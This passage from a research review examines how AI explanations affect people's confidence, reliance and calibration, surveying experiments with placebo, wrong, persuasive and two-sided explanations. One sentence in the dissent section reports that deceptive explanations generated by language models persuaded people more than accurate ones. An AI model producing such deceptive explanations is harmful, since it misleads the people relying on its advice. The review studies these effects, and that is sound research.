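Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as analogues of human behaviour and call for tests with people. They think prose might mislead people even more, because fluent writing tends to be persuasive, but their experiments cannot test this.

Hong and Roth asked people and language models some of the same questions about how GPT-4 would answer. The models matched people's yes/no predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random answers would match about half the time, and a judge that was right 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to people's, would match about 56%.

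Those two figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two judges. The breakdown by question type implies that the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, matched people only 56.6% of the time in both conditions, so the more capable model was not a better substitute for these participants. Agreement also varied widely by question type. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people on 82% of the questions with added facts but only 30% of those with a reversed assumption.

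Using models in place of people also overstated how much explanations help. Across all the models whose answers they predicted, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with two points for people. Part of this difference arose because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical set of questions, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 14 points instead of 30.

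A model might still rank explanations correctly even if its scores differ from people's. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out when this should work. Let μ_i and μ_j be people's average scores with two explanations, and ε_i and ε_j the model's errors in estimating those averages. The model is certain to preserve the order if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

A model that overestimates every score by the same amount still ranks the explanations correctly. Small differences between explanations, such as the 0.14-point rise in confidence from real prose in the placebo test, are harder to reproduce because even slightly unequal errors can reverse them. A change in discrimination is even harder to reproduce because it involves four averages, for confidence in right and wrong answers, each with and without prose.

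Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the results of five human studies. In one of those studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a predictive model. The language models' rankings of the explanations correlated positively with the human ranking in 12 of 14 cases, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only five. A random ranking of three explanations would correlate positively half the time. The researchers recommend using language models to complement human studies. They did not include stated confidence among their five measures of usefulness.

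Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a decision closer to trusting an AI's answer. In the original study, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to use it or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu gave the same questions to several open models, but they had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, so they could compare only how often people and models chose to use the AI's answer overall.

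Some models were far from the human results. When a college maths answer began with strong certainty, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while one model, Qwen 7B, did so 5.2% of the time. With weak certainty, people relied on the answer 14.6% of the time, while Phi 3.5 did so 83.3% of the time. In a separate test, the closest model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It missed the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, by 8.3 points, a larger error than the 4.6 points that would have resulted from assuming no differences at all.

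One larger model ordered the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But certainty wording has such a strong effect that a rule based on wording alone would reach 0.94. Wang and Hu conclude that their models cannot replace human measurements of reliance. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better.

GPT-4o, one of the two electricity judges, was also a poor substitute for people in a different kind of task. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared it with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. They present this as a case study of the difficulties, not a general verdict on simulated participants.

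### Models that predict other models

Experiments in which one model predicts another's answers can still show whether an explanation contains useful information. Mayne and colleagues had five models predict other models' answers, with and without those models' explanations of their own answers. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two recorded characteristics.

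The researchers express the benefit as the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The normalised gain is therefore 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%.

Most of this benefit does not require special insight into the model that gave the answer. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The substitutes also retained about nine-tenths of the gain in the other families. The remaining advantage is consistent evidence that explanations can reveal something about the decisions of the models that wrote them.

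The explanations also reduced a bias in the predictor models, which predicted too often that the answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. People may not share this bias. Stronger predictors gained less from the explanations. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B but by only 4.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, which already did well without them.

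These averages hide some failures. On moral dilemmas, explanations from one mid-sized Gemma model increased prediction errors by about 30%.

In their later study, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attribution method identified the sentence or word that most influenced the original answer. This result was either put into words with a template or rewritten as fluent prose by GPT-4o mini. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

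| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word, in a template | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 2.1 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 |

A plain template that quoted the right sentence helped far more than fluent prose, which added little. For systems that turn SHAP values into narratives, better writing may therefore not make the underlying information more useful for prediction.

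The large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes partly from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini predict the other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting those of the other two models.

Some reasoning may also nearly give the answer away. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the printed reasoning, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini had first predicted a date, but with the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. In another case, the reasoning misled GPT-5 mini into replacing a correct prediction with a prediction of no answer. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people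 would learn from the same explanations.

For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order, with short explanations written for the user helping more than the models' reasoning traces. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. In an initial analysis, they also found that explanations tended to help more when the model being explained stated higher confidence in its own answer.

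## Why explanations raise confidence, and experiments that alter them

An explanation may raise confidence because it is good evidence that a prediction is right. It may also draw attention to one side of the question, give readers a feeling of understanding, or reassure them just by being there. These accounts imply different results when researchers change the text or the way people use it. Few experiments compare the accounts directly, and many of the relevant ones measured trust or accuracy instead of confidence.

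### Explanations as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that an explanation justifies. It works with odds, the chance that a prediction is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | right) / P(text | wrong)

The last fraction compares how often such a text comes with right predictions and how often it comes with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a reader finds its explanations convincing for 90% of its right predictions. The first line below shows how much a convincing explanation should change her confidence in a prediction if she also finds 90% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. The second line shows the change if she finds only 60% of them convincing.

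70/30 × 90/90 = 2.33, or 70% confidence

70/30 × 90/60 = 3.50, or 78% confidence

In the first case, she learns nothing from the text. Explanations can improve discrimination only if they read differently for right and wrong predictions.

In the second case, an unconvincing explanation should lower her confidence to 37% (odds of 70/30 × 10/40 = 0.58). Her confidence would still average 70% over all predictions. So if her confidence in the model starts at the right level, informative explanations should raise it for some predictions and lower it for others. If the average rises, she was underconfident before or she gives the text too much weight. Her confidence in her own answers, however, should rise if the explanations help her answer better.

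In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian model of this kind to study 257 medical students. Each student chose a medication in 15 cases by dividing 100 percentage points among five options. The students then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

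The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. When the recommendation was wrong, the reasons also raised the students' certainty from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 1 means putting all the points on one option. Judging by how they changed their minds, the students treated correct explained recommendations as 88.2% likely to be right and incorrect ones as 79.2% likely to be right.

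Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's reasons are equally persuasive whether the model is right or wrong, because it writes them from what it observes, whatever the truth is. That doesn't follow, because some cases may be confusing enough that the model both writes weaker reasons and makes more mistakes. Its reasons would then carry some information about whether it is right. The self-contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were an example.

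The researchers also found that explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more for wrong recommendations (0.084) than for right ones (0.030). They interpret this as a loss of discernment. This may be partly because students already agreed with the right recommendations more often, so their beliefs had less room to change.

### Reasons on one side

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed in *Reasons for Confidence* that people are overconfident in their own answers partly because they look for reasons that support the answer they have chosen and neglect the reasons against it.

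In their first experiment, 68 people answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Before answering a second set, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. In another experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each. The table shows the results without and with written reasons. C is the part of the Brier score that measures poor calibration.

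| Reasons written | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

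Writing all the reasons significantly reduced overconfidence. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, probably because people already think of one when they judge an answer. This lack of change also makes practice an unlikely explanation for the improvement elsewhere, since every group first answered questions without writing reasons.

Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons helped in the second experiment, but the evidence for "only" is weak. C fell by 0.006 both with one contradicting reason and with one supporting and one contradicting reason, but only the first change was significant.

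Most AI explanations support a single answer. If they raise confidence by supplying supporting reasons, they should add little for readers who already have such reasons and much more for readers who know nothing about the subject. The skin-diagnosis experiments of Xu and colleagues do not fit this pattern well. Text explanations raised doctors' confidence slightly more than the AI's prediction alone did and barely affected lay people's, although neither difference was significant. Reading a reason may also affect people differently from writing one.

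In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed earlier experiments and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. According to Koehler, people explaining a possibility temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it would account for the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives. Someone who reads why a mole might be melanoma may do the same, since she has to suppose for a moment that it is melanoma to follow the argument.

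The studies Koehler reviewed had people produce explanations or imagine scenarios. In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) gave people finished explanations instead. In the first of five experiments, 130 people read claims, for example that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Some also read explanations. The one for the Black Death claim was that people stayed at home and avoided the infected. Those who read explanations had an average confidence of 70.0% in the claims, compared with 58.9% for those who read only the claims.

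In the second experiment, the claims came from a character in a dialogue. When the character explained a claim, participants' confidence in it rose from 51.0% to 61.7%, and their rating of the character's reliability rose from 45.0% to 58.4%. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived reliability accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. But participants rated both at the same time, so believing the claim could also have made them trust the character more.

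People who can explain something often know more about it, so it is reasonable to treat a person's explanation as a sign of reliability. People also tend to hesitate and hedge when they are unsure. Khanna and colleagues point out that a language model can write fluently whether it is right or wrong, so a reader who judges its text the same way may trust it too much. Tešić and Hahn did not score the claims as true or false, so their results concern the level of confidence, not its calibration.

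### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how a device such as a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion.

Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colours and numbers showed the SHAP value of each feature. Participants then wrote an explanation of how the AI worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and saw how many they got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A moderator guided 40 of them by video call, and another 107 worked alone online. The online group also rated their understanding before they saw any SHAP values.

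| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

SHAP values significantly raised the online group's sense of understanding. But participants in the two groups predicted only 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight outputs correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower on average than before they had seen any SHAP values.

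Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. The online group noticed their mistake only when they saw their scores. They were also more confident in their individual predictions than the moderated group, although those predictions were further from the AI's. Chromik and colleagues do not report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions.

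The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding, but not that SHAP values caused most of the error. The online group's first rating was already 4.33, and everyone had seen SHAP values before taking the test. Prose might create a stronger feeling of understanding than a coloured table, as the sentence about expert agreement did in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

### Explanations without content

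If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an empty one should work as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues ran the classic test of this in 1978. A researcher asked people at a library copier for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the experiment to AI.

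Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use an app that recommended meals to a mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten people saw real explanations, ten saw no explanation, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nine people in the placebo group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten in the real-explanation group and two in the group that saw no explanation.

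For lunch, the app recommended salad, which the mother disliked. Four people in each explanation group chose it anyway, and nobody did without an explanation. But the placebo text also gave participants a reason to choose the salad, because it told them they would get the best result by following the recommendation. With ten people per group, the results are only suggestive.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security payments. After each of ten practice cases, one group received an explanation with useful information, another received a placebo explanation that added nothing, and the third received no explanation. All three groups then worked through ten cases without help.

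People rated the useful and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebo group. The placebo group did no better than people given no explanations. The researchers had found a similar advantage for useful explanations in a chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). One placebo explanation in that experiment was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful version was that the move attacked the king and rook at once.

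These results concern satisfaction and learning, and it is unclear whether placebos also raise confidence in a particular prediction. Shymanski and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings. In one, placebo explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they reduced uncertainty only when people thought a human had written them. In a third, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to significantly different levels of confidence, so content mattered. The placebo test with language models as judges was inconclusive about whether placebos raise confidence.

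The sheer amount of text can also raise confidence, even when the text is relevant. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts. Their confidence grew with each part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Longer explanations had a similar effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

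### Wrong explanations

If readers check what an explanation says, factual errors in it should change their decisions. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 69 people who identified birds in photographs. Each person first named the species without help, then saw an AI's prediction with a sentence describing the bird, and answered again.

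The AI was right about six of the twelve birds. For half of its right predictions and half of its wrong ones, the explanation contained a factual error about the predicted species. The other explanations were accurate about the predicted species, even when the prediction was wrong. For example, when the AI mistook another bird for an American goldfinch, a correct explanation described the goldfinch as a small yellow bird with black and white wings.

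The 28 non-experts were right 48.8% of the time with correct explanations and 42.9% with incorrect ones. The difference is ten answers, with 168 in each condition, and could be due to chance. The 41 experts were right about 57% of the time and rejected wrong predictions more often than the non-experts did. Whether the explanation sounded assertive or tentative had no significant effect on reliance.

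In this experiment, the researchers made errors in the explanation independent of whether the prediction was right, so the errors gave no information about the prediction. A reader who distrusted every prediction with a faulty explanation would have rejected as many right predictions as wrong ones. In a real system, faulty explanations might be more common with wrong predictions, and noticing them would then be useful. Morrison and colleagues report accuracy and reliance but not stated confidence, so the effect on confidence is unknown.

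Wrong explanations can also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect text explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked alone.

### More and less persuasive explanations

Marusich and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether persuasive wording damages calibration. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a given income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After each of 20 decisions, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

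The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance but lower accuracy and weaken the link between confidence and correctness. They found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44) and no evidence of a substantial effect on the link. Neutral explanations raised reliance most, and the only significant difference in reliance was between neutral explanations and the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

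Marusich and colleagues call the link between confidence and correctness "calibration", but it measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. They do not report mean confidence for each kind of explanation, so prose explanations may have made people more confident overall without changing discrimination. Participants also received feedback after every decision, which may have helped them keep their confidence in check. Users of real systems often lack such feedback.

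In an exploratory analysis, people in the explanation groups followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. This fits the evidence account, because GPT-4o used the same style whether it was right or wrong. It also fits the idea that any coherent reason is enough. It is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the one-sided account, in which a more forceful argument should produce more reliance.

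Participants took much longer to decide with extremely persuasive explanations, measured from when the text finished appearing. A smaller share of participants were more accurate than the AI with the two persuasive styles (22.5% and 23.8%) than with neutral text (31.2%) or no explanation (30.0%), but these differences were not significant.

### Arguments for and against

Since people neglect reasons against an answer, an obvious remedy is to supply those reasons. When Koriat and colleagues had people list reasons on both sides, mean confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4.0, although the rise in accuracy was not significant. People spent about three minutes on each question, and some found the procedure annoying.

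It is less clear whether reading arguments for both sides works as well as writing them. Palod and colleagues' test of two-sided explanations was too small to establish that they improve accuracy, and its main results do not cover confidence.

A two-sided text can still favour one side. In one of Khanna and colleagues' cases, about a patient with heart disease, GPT-4o described the benefits of one drug but then explained why doctors should prefer another. Koriat and colleagues also noticed that when people wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one, which may be why the exercise had little effect.

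A separate dissenting explanation could avoid this by making the best case against the prediction. *Known Unknowns* (2015) reports that groups can reduce overconfidence by choosing one member to argue for the alternative. The closest evidence with AI is Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, where teams often had to choose between two agents that disagreed. However, the study did not isolate the effect of the explanations.

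Dissent could reduce overconfidence without improving discrimination. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a reader is 85% sure of every prediction. If a dissenting text lowers her confidence to 70% each time, her overconfidence disappears, but she still cannot tell which predictions are wrong. If she acts only on predictions she is at least 80% sure of, she will go from accepting them all to rejecting them all, including the 70% that are right. To improve discrimination, the dissent has to be less convincing when the prediction is right.

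Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations generated by language models were more persuasive than accurate ones. Generated arguments against a correct prediction could therefore persuade people to reject it.

### Answering before reading

People who commit to their own answer before reading the AI's argument have at least one alternative in mind, which Koehler's account suggests should limit the rise in confidence. Their confidence can still rise, however. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study stated their beliefs before they saw any advice, and explanations still made them more certain when the advice was wrong. The puzzle solvers in Cohen and colleagues' three-stage experiment also answered first, and their confidence rose after the explanation while their accuracy did not.

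Neither experiment had a group that saw the explanation before answering, so the rise might have been larger without the initial answer. Xu and colleagues varied whether the AI's advice came before or after the doctors' own answers. Among doctors who saw text explanations, more appeared to defer to the AI when its advice came first, but the groups were very small. Morrison and colleagues had everybody answer first, so their experiment cannot test the effect of order.

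Answering first can also make people stick with a wrong answer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, when the AI's answer differed from the participants' own, those who had been most confident switched to it much less often than those who had been least confident.

### Showing uncertainty separately

A probability beside the explanation could remind readers that the prediction may be wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. That experiment did not combine the uncertainty information with persuasive prose.

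Khanna and colleagues tested explanations and probabilities together. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw GPT-4o's two best options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that the probabilities made students doubtful, and the explanation then made them wrongly certain.

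The difference of 3.5 points is uncertain because each of the four groups saw only about 260 wrong recommendations. It also does not mean that students who saw probabilities did worse overall. Probabilities alone may have protected them from wrong advice, so the explanation had more protection to undo. In the published example, the explanation repeated the probabilities, so the uncertainty was not separate from the argument. Changing the wording to match the model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, avoids putting a number that indicates doubt next to confident text.

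According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson found that permanent disclaimers tended to improve reliance on language models, while other interventions reduced overreliance but could slow decisions.

Another option is to leave out the explanation when the model is unsure. Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above the 85th percentile would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% if every recommendation had one. They calculated this from their data and did not test the rule on new participants. The rule would withhold useful explanations for many correct recommendations. Users might also learn that a missing explanation means the model is unsure, which could lead them to reject correct recommendations.

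### Testing the reader

Chromik and colleagues' experiment suggests a different approach, in which people test their understanding before they rely on it. Seeing their test results lowered people's ratings of their understanding, and 69% of the online group and 85% of the moderated group agreed that the procedure helped them judge their understanding. The moderated group spent almost half an hour on the procedure. Chromik and colleagues did not test whether participants' later confidence was better calibrated.

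Training with feedback has a better record of improving calibration. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned how well calibrated they had been. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points, with almost all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback. The improvement did not carry over to a task with different content, so someone trained on one AI system's predictions might need new training for another's.
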